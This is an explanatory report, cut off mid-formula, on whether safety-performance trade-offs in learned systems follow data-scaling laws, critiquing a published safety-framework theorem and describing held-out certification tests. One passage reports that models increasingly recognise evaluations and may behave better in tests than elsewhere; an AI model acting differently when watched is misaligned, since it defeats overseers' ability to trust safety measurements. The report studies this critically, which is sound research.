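# Do safety-performance trade-offs in learned systems follow a data-scaling law, and what would such a law have to assume?

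## What a safety-performance frontier is and what a data-scaling law would say about it

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. Its makers can often make it safer by making it less useful. A chatbot that refuses more requests gives out less dangerous information but also turns away more people with ordinary questions. A self-driving car that brakes more readily hits fewer pedestrians but takes longer to arrive. More data tends to reduce the trade-off, because a system that distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones more accurately can limit its precautions to the dangerous ones. Scaling laws, which are formulas relating a system's error to the resources used to train it, might predict the size of that improvement before anyone pays for the data.

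Measuring the trade-off requires a number for safety and a number for performance. The safety number is the violation rate, which is the share of cases in which the system breaks its stated safety constraint. The performance number is a score on the system's intended task, such as the share of ordinary questions it answers. A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted. If a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and answers five of the harmful ones, its violation rate is 5% if only harmful requests count and 0.05% if all requests count.

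The safety-performance frontier is the set of best attainable pairs of safety and performance for a given system and amount of data. A pair is on the frontier if neither safety nor performance can be improved without worsening the other. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier, and they call a change that improves one without worsening the other a Pareto improvement.

### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

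Take a chatbot with a filter in front of it. The filter gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses every request that scores above a threshold. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, and performance is the share of harmless requests that the chatbot answers. With invented numbers, the frontier might look like this before and after the developer retrains the filter on more examples:

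| Violation rate | Harmless requests answered, first filter | Harmless requests answered, retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 5% | 91% | 97% |
| 2% | 80% | 91% |
| 1% | 65% | 84% |

Each threshold selects one row as the operating point. Lowering the first filter's threshold moves the operating point down the second column, so the chatbot gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests. This moves the developer along a frontier and needs no new data. Retraining moves the frontier itself, from the second column to the third. At a violation rate of 2%, the chatbot then answers 91% of harmless requests instead of 80%.

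In real training runs, it is easy to mistake the limit of one training method for a limit on all agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents (language models that act through software tools) trained under a range of configurations, safety and helpfulness fell on a single downward line (R² = 0.77), with no clear Pareto improvement. Even training for both goals at once only produced another point on the line. Yet the training data included the behaviour of models that scored highly on both, and a simple strategy of looking things up and then offering the user options without acting also did well. Better combinations of safety and helpfulness were therefore possible, and the line shows only what that training method could reach.

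*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports a result that looks more like a movement of the frontier. The researchers first trained a model for helpfulness, then gave it a fixed set of safety examples plus between 0 and 5,000 synthetic examples that mix several intentions in one request. As the synthetic share grew, the model's win rate on helpfulness rose to as much as 73% while its harmlessness rate stayed above 97%. However, the researchers report only one operating point for each amount of data and did not fit a formula to the results.

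### The formula, its exponent and its floor

A data-scaling law is a formula that predicts a measured quantity from the amount of data and that researchers have tested on amounts they did not use to fit it. The usual form is

error = a · n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of examples. The exponent b is the power to which the formula raises the amount of data (papers often print it with its minus sign), and it sets how fast the error falls. The floor c is the error that remains however much data of the same kind one adds. The constant a sets the size of the part that data can remove. When there is no floor, the formula is a power law, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A floor bends the line until it runs flat.

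Increasing the data tenfold multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−b). This leaves 32% of it when the exponent b is 0.5 and 79% when b is 0.1.

The floor can matter more than the exponent. Suppose a filter has a = 2 and b = 0.5, so that with 10,000 examples the removable part of the error is 2%. If the floor is 0.1%, the total error is 2.1%, and ten times the data reduces it to 0.7%. If the floor is 5%, the same increase reduces the error from 7.0% to 5.6%, and a further tenfold increase, to a million examples, reduces it only to 5.2%, so most of the original error remains.

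*Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) proves this pattern for a simplified version of recovering an image from noisy measurements. The error bound has one term that depends on the noise and others that shrink as examples accumulate. Once the shrinking terms are small next to the noise term, more examples stop helping. Wrong labels can also create a floor. If 3% of the yes-or-no labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect filter will have a measured error of 3%.

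### Where the idea comes from

Statistical theory had long predicted power-law learning curves with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured the curves for translation, language, image and speech models in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained the models on subsets of a data set, roughly doubling the subset each time, and scored every model on the same held-out examples. Error followed a power law in all four domains, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the removable error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better model designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. The team also described a small-data region where models do no better than guessing, and an error floor that more data cannot lower, which they had reached only in toy problems.

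Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the approach to the loss of language models, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their exponent for data was about 0.095, so ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20%. Their data formula had no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten out eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put one in. From more than 400 models they fitted

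loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor, which should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of text. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget. Later work has been less kind to the formula as a forecast. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the original measurements well but predicts held-out larger runs worse and worse as the gap in computing power widens.

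### Why a frontier is harder to predict than a loss

A law for loss gives one number for each amount of data. A frontier is a curve, and a law for it has to predict where the whole curve goes. One way to write such a law is to hold the violation rate at some value v and ask how far the best available performance falls short of a perfect score:

shortfall(v, n) = a(v) · n^(−b(v)) + c(v)

The three constants are now functions of the violation rate v. With more data, the filter might improve quickly at a violation rate of 10% but hardly at all at 0.1%, where success depends on rare and difficult requests. A law fitted at 10% would then mislead anyone who has to operate at 0.1%. The floors c(v) together form the frontier that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. More data eventually removes the trade-off only if c(v) is zero at every violation rate.

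There is good reason to expect different exponents for different measures. Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers on the same images by whether the model's first guess was right and by whether the right answer was among its first five, and found exponents of 0.309 and 0.488. Ten times the data would therefore remove about half of the first kind of error and two thirds of the second. Safety and performance differ more than those two scores do, so their exponents probably differ too.

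Safety may not have a single exponent either. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asked how much effort it takes to hold a fixed safety target as models grow. In a pilot on the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the effort scaled as model size to the power −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for models' self-reported dispositions. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. These pilot results concern model size, not data, but they are a reason not to fit one curve to "safety".

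A law for a whole frontier is possible in principle. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives one for the trade-off between a classifier's loss and its fairness, measured as the difference in outcomes between demographic groups. It is meant for US discrimination cases, where the claimant may have to show that a less discriminatory system with comparable performance exists. Tracing the frontier directly would mean training many large models. Instead, a claimant can fit the paper's formula, which is an upper bound on the frontier, with as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the large one in dispute. The derivation assumes a particular process for generating the data and a certain symmetry in the models on the frontier. The formula held up in simulations that broke these assumptions, but the data were synthetic. The result depends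 on knowing the shape of the curve before fitting it, and for most safety constraints nobody has derived that shape.

Fitting a law to a single score that combines safety and performance can hide a loss in either one, as the table above shows. Suppose the combined score is the average of the share of harmless requests answered and the share of harmful requests refused. The first filter, at a violation rate of 2%, scores 89. The retrained filter scores 94.5 at a violation rate of either 2% or 10%. A developer watching only the average would see the same gain in both cases, though at 10% the chatbot answers five times as many harmful requests as before. The average can also hide a loss of performance. It rises from 93.5 to 94.5 when the developer goes from the first filter at 10% to the retrained one at 2%, while the share of harmless requests answered drops from 97% to 91%. A curve fitted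 to such averages could extrapolate perfectly and still leave the violation rate unknown.

### Three meanings of "more data"

The n in the formula can count different kinds of data. One is general training data, from which a system learns its task, such as web text for a language model or recorded driving for a car. This data has no labels marking it as safe or unsafe. More of it can improve performance, and perhaps safety too, if the system gets better at recognizing the situations it encounters.

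Safety-labelled training data consists of training examples that someone has marked as safe or unsafe. In the chatbot example, these are the requests from which the filter learns its risk scores. They usually cost more per item than general training data, and the amounts are far smaller. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, varied the number of labels from 32 to a million, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted general training data in hundreds of billions of tokens.

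Calibration data is held-out labelled data used only to set a threshold or certify a violation rate. It does not change the trained filter, so it cannot move the frontier, but it helps the developer estimate where on the frontier the system is. With 100 held-out harmful requests, one extra failure changes the measured violation rate by one percentage point, so a developer who must stay below 2% has to choose a much stricter threshold to be sure. With 10,000, the developer can use a smaller safety margin, and the chatbot answers more harmless requests even though the filter is no better. On a plot of performance against data, this gain would look much like learning, but it comes from measuring the violation rate more precisely and ends once the developer knows that rate precisely.

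### Pretraining loss and the later stages of training

The most studied scaling laws concern pretraining loss, the loss of a language model after its first stage of training, on a large body of text. If that loss determined both safety and performance, we could use the existing laws to answer this report's question. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

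Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). (The "frontier" in the title is the leading edge of AI development.) He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Performance and safety can therefore both change a great deal while the pretraining loss stays the same.

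For performance, the published figures support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score, 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news summary of Kaplan's article.

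Kaplan thinks loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and performance is one axis of the frontier. Researchers have tended to consider predictions of task scores from training budget unreliable, but the relationship may be more regular than they thought. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of data to model size is constant.

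The evidence on safety is only suggestive. IT之家 also lists misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated tests, where lower is better, and they fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The scores also cover only four finished models, each at a single operating point, and don't show how much performance each model gave up to reach its score.

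## A theorem and three experiments that link labelled safety data to the frontier

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, propose a law for the trade-off itself. They describe a safety system that can be added to any trained model and prove a theorem about how much safety-labelled data it needs. They test the system on a simulated robot, a language model and a production-planning problem. They write that, to their knowledge, the theorem is the first scaling law in AI safety research. They posted the paper in April 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

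Whether it is the first depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) had already reported that language models' resistance to attacks follows clear trends with model size if the models were trained on such attacks. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, public by February 2025, showed that the risk of the riskiest queries to a model follows a power law in the number of queries. Neither result relates the amount of labelled data to a trade-off between safety and performance, so the narrower claim may still be right.

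### How the system chooses an action

The user specifies a safety constraint and the highest probability of breaking it that they will accept, such as harmful answers in less than 1% of cases. They also specify an objective to maximise and a default action known to be safe.

The underlying model first proposes candidate actions. For the language model these are 16 answers to a prompt, and for the robot they are combinations of a push and a turn. A safety classifier, a second and often smaller network, then labels each candidate safe or unsafe.

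The classifier makes mistakes, so the system has to estimate how far to trust its labels. For this it uses what Kim and colleagues call internal test data, which are examples whose true label is known. Suppose these data contain 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe actions, and the classifier labels 10 of the unsafe ones safe (1%) and 900 of the safe ones safe (90%). Suppose also that one action in ten is unsafe in use, a figure that the user has to supply. By Bayes' rule, an action labelled safe is then unsafe with probability

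0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.12%

This estimate is probably too low, because the classifier also trains on the internal test data and will be more accurate on them than on new cases. Kim and colleagues therefore recount the data with a margin, ξ. An unsafe action now counts as labelled safe if moving the classifier's raw scores by up to ξ could give it that label. A safe action counts only if it would keep the label after any such move. If the counts change from 10 to 40 and from 900 to 700, and no unsafe action keeps its safe label under every move, the estimated risk rises to

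0.04 × 0.1 / (0.70 × 0.9) = 0.63%

A user who tolerates at most 0.5% would accept these actions on the plain estimate but not on the pessimistic one.

Finally, an optimiser picks the best candidate whose pessimistic risk is below the user's threshold. If no candidate qualifies, the system takes the default action. The robot brakes as hard as it can, and the language model replies that it can't answer the question. The user can change the threshold without retraining. The system then moves to a different operating point by adding a constant to the classifier's scores.

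Pessimism lowers performance because it makes the system reject safe candidates. More internal test data should allow a smaller margin, which is how data are supposed to improve the frontier. The usual alternative is to keep the test data out of training altogether, which makes the check simpler but leaves fewer labels to learn from.

Kim and colleagues prove that a large enough margin makes the estimate safe. They call a set of n examples ζ-informative if the balls of radius ζ around any k of them together contain at least k/n of the probability. A small ζ means the examples cover the possible cases densely. If the classifier is also smooth, so that inputs within ζ of each other get scores within ξ of each other, then its true error rates lie between the low and high counts. Every action that passes the pessimistic test then meets the user's threshold, provided the user's prior is right.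 But they concede that the margins used in practice, including in their experiments, may be smaller than the guarantee requires. The experiments therefore show how well the method works, but the proof does not certify their results.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is calling an unsafe action safe, and a Type II error is calling a safe action unsafe. In version 6 of the paper, the expected number N of labelled examples needed to keep the probability of each below p satisfies

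N ≤ A · p^(−2d)

where A is a constant and d is the dimension of the space of possible cases. A case here is a situation paired with an action. The theorem has these conditions:

- The space of cases is compact, which means that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover it. One fixed probability distribution on this space produces the labelled examples and defines the error rates.
- There is a sharply defined safe set, so that every case is either safe or unsafe and one could in principle tell which.
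- The boundary of the safe set is thin. For small r, the probability of a case within distance r of the boundary is at most a constant times r.
- Every ball of radius r has probability at least κ · r^d for some constant κ, so no part of the space is too rare to sample.
- The classifier can divide the space in any way whatever.

The theorem's assumption of a sharp safe set is a strong one. In the robot experiment, a case counts as unsafe if a collision follows within 60 time steps. That depends on the robot's later actions, which are partly random, so the same situation and action can get either label. No classifier can then reduce both errors to zero, so the learning curve has a floor, whereas the theorem assumes there is none.

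The condition on the classifier is also a poor fit for the experiments. For text, Kim and colleagues limited the classifier's training to a very small set of adjustments because a more flexible network would have overfitted.

### The covering proof

The proof analyses a simple rule rather than a trained network. The rule calls a case safe if it lies within distance ζ of a labelled safe example. Suppose there are enough examples for the balls of radius ζ around them to cover the whole space.

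If the rule classifies an unsafe case as safe, that case lies within ζ of a safe example, so it is in a thin shell just outside the safe set. The thin-boundary condition limits the probability of this shell to a constant times ζ. If the rule classifies a safe case as unsafe, no safe example lies within ζ of it. Since the balls cover everything, an unsafe example must lie within ζ, so the case is in a thin shell just inside the safe set. The probability of this shell is also at most a constant times ζ. Setting ζ to a suitable constant times p therefore keeps both errors below p.

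We still need to work out how many random examples it takes to cover the space at radius ζ. We can choose m centres, at least ζ/4 apart, so that balls of radius ζ/2 around them cover the space. Balls of radius ζ/8 around the same centres do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Each has probability at least κ(ζ/8)^d, so m is at most 8^d / (κζ^d). Once each ball of radius ζ/2 contains a labelled example, the balls of radius ζ around the examples cover the space.

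Each of these m balls has probability at least q = κ(ζ/2)^d. After n random examples, a given ball is still empty with probability at most (1 − q)^n. By the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the separate failures, at least one ball is still empty with probability at most m(1 − q)^n. The expected number of examples is the sum, over all n from zero upwards, of the probability that the covering is still incomplete:

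N ≤ Σ m(1 − q)^n = m/q ≤ 16^d / (κ²ζ^(2d))

Since ζ is proportional to p, this is the bound A · p^(−2d).

The 2 in the exponent comes from a wasteful last step. For small n, the quantity m(1 − q)^n is far above 1, though no probability can be. Capping it at 1 leaves about ln(m)/q terms equal to 1, followed by a tail that adds at most about 1/q. The bound becomes

N ≤ (ln m + 1)/q + 1

which is of order p^(−d) · log(1/p). For a sense of the difference, take 1,000 separate regions that each have probability 0.001. The uncapped sum gives a million examples and the capped one about 7,900. The true expected number is about 7,500.

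Version 3 of the paper gave a different exponent, −n_y, where n_y is the dimension of the measurements. That version's result is close to the capped result, but it has no logarithm and does not count the dimensions of the action.

### What the exponent implies

The dimension has an enormous effect on the bound. This is how many times more data it takes to halve p:

| Dimension d | Version 6 bound | Capped bound, without the logarithm |
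|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 62 | about 2 × 10^37 | about 5 × 10^18 |

The last row is for the robot experiment, where an observation has 60 dimensions and an action has two. Version 6 describes d as the dimension of the input space, but the proof covers situations and actions together, so d is 62. Halving p therefore multiplies the bound by 2^124.

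Conversely, increasing the number of labelled cases from 10,000 to 10 million lowers the p in the version 6 bound by only about 5%. This corresponds to an exponent b of 1/124, or 0.008, in the formula from the previous section, whereas Hestness and colleagues mostly found exponents of 0.07 or more.

The constant raises the bound further. Since κζ^d is a lower limit on a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the bound in the proof is at least 16^d. With 62 dimensions, that is more than 10^74 examples at any error rate. Even the capped bound is at least 2^62, or about 5 × 10^18. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a system with 10^7 examples, and any gains at that scale must have another explanation. The network probably exploits regularities in the task and generalises much further from its examples than the proof allows.

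The effective dimension may be lower than 62, because the robot moves on a flat floor among a limited number of obstacles and its 60 readings do not vary independently. But for a thousandfold increase in data to halve p, the dimension would have to be about 5 under the version 6 bound, or about 10 under the capped one. It is unclear what d should be for text.

A more basic problem with using the theorem as a forecast is that it gives only an upper limit on the data needed, and the true requirement may be far smaller. If the boundary of the safe set were a flat plane, then by standard learning theory on the order of (d/p) · log(1/p) examples would be enough, and the exponent on p would be 1 in any dimension. A data-scaling law has to predict how fast the error falls, but the theorem is compatible with almost any speed above a very slow minimum. Kim and colleagues describe their experiments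 as confirming the scaling law, but a rising curve of nearly any slope would fit the theorem, and at these amounts of data even a flat curve would not have contradicted it.

### From classification errors to the frontier

The theorem is about a classifier's mistakes, and getting from those to a frontier takes further assumptions.

The difficulty for safety is that the optimiser chooses among candidates, while p is an average over a fixed distribution. Suppose 15 of the 16 candidate answers to a prompt are harmful, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one harmful answer gets through. An optimiser that prefers detailed answers might then pick that one, and the violation rate on such prompts would be 14% instead of 1%. In their text experiment, Kim and colleagues choose at random among the permitted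 answers, which would roughly halve the rate in this example.

The theorem includes no premise about how much a Type II error reduces reward, and one is needed to draw conclusions about performance. The simplest such premise is that wrongly rejecting a safe action never reduces reward by more than a fixed amount. The average loss from a single decision is then at most p times that amount. This bound may be far too pessimistic for the robot, which compares about 250 candidate actions at each step in training and can usually find another one nearly as good. It may also be too optimistic, because the robot makes thousands of decisions in a row and one needless stop affects everything that follows.

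It also uses the same p for both kinds of error, so it covers only the case where the two limits are equal and does not determine the shape of the frontier.

### The robot experiment

The experiments are much stronger evidence for the system than for the law. The most striking result comes from SafetyGym, a set of OpenAI simulations in which a small robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. The main comparison is with PPO-Lag, a version of the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO that penalizes collisions and adjusts the penalty during training to keep collisions near a set limit.

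Kim and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and PPO-Lag agents for 10,000 epochs of 30,000 steps each. They used these agents to collect 10 million labelled cases, half safe and half unsafe, and then trained their own system for another 1,000 epochs. Over 10 million evaluation actions, their system had 3 collisions, while PPO-Lag agents with about the same reward had between 1,000 and 3,000.

Comparing collisions at equal reward is the right test of whether the frontier has moved. The difference is far too large to be luck in the evaluation. If collisions are independent, the exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is less than a hundredth of 1,000. However, the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this experiment. The evaluation also covered ten thresholds, and the headline figure may come from one of the best.

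Extra experience alone does not explain the result. Collecting the labels took 300 to 500 million steps, depending on the agent, so the researchers also trained the baseline agents for 30,000 epochs to give them a comparable amount of data. They included rejection sampling too, which filters actions with an ordinarily trained classifier but omits the pessimistic test and the further training of the agent. Neither the baseline agents nor rejection sampling reached the same level of safety.

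The labels would be hard to obtain outside a simulator. The researchers recorded a case every ten steps and marked it unsafe if a collision followed within 60 steps, so each collision produces about six unsafe labels. Five million unsafe labels therefore represent about 800,000 collisions.

### The scaling plots

Kim and colleagues tested the law by training two agents, one based on PPO and one on PPO-Lag, with ten amounts of internal test data between 10,000 and 10 million. They report that the results improve with more data. They mention no random seeds or repetitions for these runs, so each point on the plot appears to come from a single training run.

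The horizontal axis shows how many labelled cases the system had at any one time. In the main experiment, newly labelled cases replaced old ones during training while the total stayed the same, and the scaling runs used the same settings. An agent listed at 10,000 cases may therefore have learned from many more during training.

A more serious problem is the margin ξ. The researchers did not derive it from the data. They set it by hand to 100,000 divided by the number of labelled cases, so it shrinks a thousandfold over the range of the plot. Their own theory would allow nothing like this. To cover a d-dimensional space with n balls, when the probability is spread fairly evenly, the radius can shrink no faster than n^(−1/d). For a classifier of fixed smoothness, the margin has to follow the radius. Starting from the same value, the two rules compare like this:

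| Labelled cases | Margin used | Margin shrinking as n^(−1/62) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 8.9 |

With a margin of 10, a labelled case counts as firmly safe only if its "safe" score exceeds its "unsafe" score by about 10. Few cases are likely to pass, because the training penalises large scores. The estimated risk of nearly every action is then very high, so the robot will tend to brake however much the classifier has learned. As the margin shrinks, the robot can act on more of the classifier's outputs. Performance would therefore probably rise along the plot even if the additional labels did not improve the classifier.

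Two control experiments could separate the effect of the margin from that of the amount of data. One would vary only the margin, with the data held at, say, a million cases, and the other would vary only the amount of data. The account of the scaling runs includes neither, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

The vertical axis is also hard to interpret. It shows a single score, the reward minus the collision rate in decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so cutting collisions tenfold adds 10 points. An agent with a reward of 15 and 0.001 collisions per epoch scores 45, and so does an agent with a reward of 25 and 0.01 collisions per epoch. The score has the same weakness as the averages in the previous section.

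The logarithm also magnifies random variation when there are few collisions. For a count of 3, the interval from 0.6 to 8.8 spans 11.5 points on this score. If collisions fell in proportion to the p in the version 6 bound, a thousandfold increase in data would add about a quarter of a point, which is too small a change to detect in the plot.

A classifier trained on 10 million labelled cases would probably still be better than one trained on 10,000. But the researchers did not fit an exponent or floor to the curve, and they did not test extrapolation by fitting a formula to the smaller amounts of data and checking its prediction for a larger amount.

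### Text generation and production planning

In the text experiment, Kim and colleagues used PPO-Lag to train OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. A smaller model with 350 million parameters served as the safety classifier. Compared with rejection sampling, the full system gave a higher share of safe answers and more helpful answers under strict thresholds. The share of harmful answers stayed below the chosen threshold in every reported setting.

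A separate model with 7 billion parameters, trained on people's preferences to score harmfulness, rated these answers instead of a human. The sign of its score supplied all 688,908 safety labels. The same model guided the training of OPT-1.3B and scored the final answers. The results therefore measure how well the system does by that model's scores. If the model scores some kinds of harmful answer wrongly, more labels from it will not correct the error, and the true violation rate will have a floor that the experiment cannot detect.

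The evaluation may also be too small to confirm very strict safety thresholds. The paper's timing figures are for 800 prompts, on which the safety system raised the answering time from 100 to 118 seconds. If the safety results use the same number of prompts, even zero harmful answers would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%.

The scaling plot for text has the same weaknesses as the one for the robot. It uses the same kind of combined score, and the researchers again made the margin inversely proportional to the amount of data. They also calculated the margin differently in the two analyses, dividing 1,722,270 by the number of labels in the main evaluation but 200,000 by that number in the scaling analysis. With the full data set, the margins are 2.5 and 0.29, so the system at the right-hand end of the scaling plot is considerably less cautious than the one in the main comparison,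 although both had the same labels available.

In version 3, Kim and colleagues name two limitations of their method. Performance can suffer when the user chooses a threshold far from the one used in training. The method also needs a lot of data relative to the number of adjustable parameters, which is why they restricted the training of the text classifier so severely. Because of the first limitation, a curve traced by changing the threshold of one trained system may lie below the frontier that separate training at each threshold could achieve.

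In the production-planning experiment, the system decides each hour how much of four products to make, using the previous 24 hours of demand. It must stop making a product when demand for it falls below a set level. The demand figures are real New York electricity and weather data, rescaled to represent sales. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the system earned more revenue than three simpler methods, especially at low violation rates, and kept violations below the chosen thresholds.

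This is the most carefully replicated of the three experiments, though the seeds changed the prices and material limits but not the demand data. It also departs from the method by using separate data for training and for the internal test during training. The researchers explain that they had too few examples for a reasonable margin to make up for using the same data for both. They trained on 2020, used 2021 for the internal test, estimated the risk afterwards on 2022, and ran the final evaluation on 2023. Some information still leaked from the final year, because they calculated the overall frequency of low demand from all four years together. With only 8,760 hours in most years, they had too little data to run a scaling experiment.

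## Guarantees from held-out tests: how much performance each labelled case buys

In the production-planning experiment, Kim and colleagues tested their system on data they had not used to train it. For a finished model, this ordinary practice yields a data-scaling law from sampling theory alone, because the safety margin a developer has to leave shrinks at a known rate as test cases are added.

In the earlier example of the chatbot with a filter, the developer has finished training the filter and wants at most 1% of harmful requests to get through. To check a threshold, they run the filter on n harmful requests not used in its training and count the failures, meaning the requests that get through.

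### How many failures a test allows

If a filter's true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, this first drops below 5% when n reaches 299. Higher rates make a clean record even less likely, so 299 cases without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%. More generally, zero failures in n cases give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

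A larger test can tolerate some failures. Let α be the limit and δ the accepted probability of certifying a filter that exceeds it. A filter with k failures passes if k or fewer failures would be sufficiently unlikely at a true rate of α:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n−i) ≤ δ

This is the exact binomial test, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a 1% limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, it allows no failures in 300 cases, 4 in 1,000 (0.4%) and 83 in 10,000 (0.83%).

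A simpler test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a fixed margin to the observed failure rate:

margin = sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Hoeffding's bound works for any score between 0 and 1, such as a graded measure of harm, but it does not account for how little rare failures vary from sample to sample. At 95% confidence the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 points for 10,000, so even 10,000 cases without a failure could not certify a 1% limit. That would take about 15,000 cases, compared with 299 under the exact binomial test, which is the better choice for yes-or-no failures. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, points out that this test is the most powerful one available without adding randomness.

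### What the margin costs in useful answers

A filter with a true violation rate of exactly 1% passes the test at most 5% of the time, so a developer who wants to pass has to aim well below the limit. The table below shows the true violation rate that gives an 80% chance of passing, and the performance at that rate. It uses the retrained filter from the first section, which answered 84% of harmless requests at a violation rate of 1%. Performance at rates below 1% is extrapolated from that filter's invented frontier by assuming normally distributed risk scores, which reproduce the four earlier points.

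| Harmful requests tested | Failures allowed | True rate to aim for | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.07% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.31% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.76% | 81% |
| 100,000 | about 948 | 0.92% | 83% |
| Unlimited | – | 1% | 84% |

Between 300 and 1,000 cases, each percentage point of performance requires about 30 more labels. That rises to about 700 labels per point between 1,000 and 10,000 cases, and to about 40,000 between 10,000 and 100,000.

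For large n, the gap between the limit and the rate to aim for is about

2.5 · sqrt(α(1 − α) / n)

where 2.5 is the sum of 1.64 for the 95% confidence and 0.84 for the 80% chance of passing. The performance lost to the margin shrinks in proportion to this gap. In the formula from the first section, the exponent is therefore 0.5, and the floor is the 16% of harmless requests that the filter would refuse at a known violation rate of 1%.

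Because of the same square root, operating close to the limit takes many more labelled cases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate the labels needed for an 80% chance of certifying each of fifty groups at once, such as fifty software tools, with a 10% error limit. If the true error is 5%, each group needs 450 cases. If it is 9%, each needs 13,407, because reducing the gap between the true error and the limit to a fifth of its size multiplies the data needed by roughly 25 to 30.

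### Searching for the best threshold

Developers want the most permissive threshold that is still safe. If they choose the threshold at which the observed failure rate just meets the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested this rule on small models that screen requests and documents. The failure rate on new data exceeded the limit in 51.7% of the cases where the rule produced a measurable result.

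They compared it with Learn Then Test, in which the developer lists the thresholds in a fixed order before seeing the calibration data, applies the exact binomial test to each in turn, and stops at the first one that fails. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, so the total risk of a wrong certificate is at most δ. Learn Then Test exceeded the limit in 7.8% of cases, and by much less than the other method. But of 47 combinations of model and data set, it certified a threshold for only 10 at a 5% limit and 36 at a 50% limit.

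The performance figures look worse when converted to violation rates. With harmful requests limited to 15% of those admitted, a model called Jev admitted 96.8% of the harmless requests in WildGuardMix, a moderation data set. Harmful requests made up 12.8% of those it admitted. Since 44% of all requests in the test were harmful, this means that Jev admitted about 18% of the harmful ones.

### Seldonian algorithms

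A developer can also build the test into training. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) calls algorithms that do this Seldonian. The user supplies a measure g of bad behaviour, which is zero or less when behaviour is acceptable, and the maximum probability δ with which the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution.

The algorithm splits the data in two. From one part it selects the candidate that performs best among those it expects to pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, which contains m cases. One version of the test is

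mean(g) + t · s / √m ≤ 0

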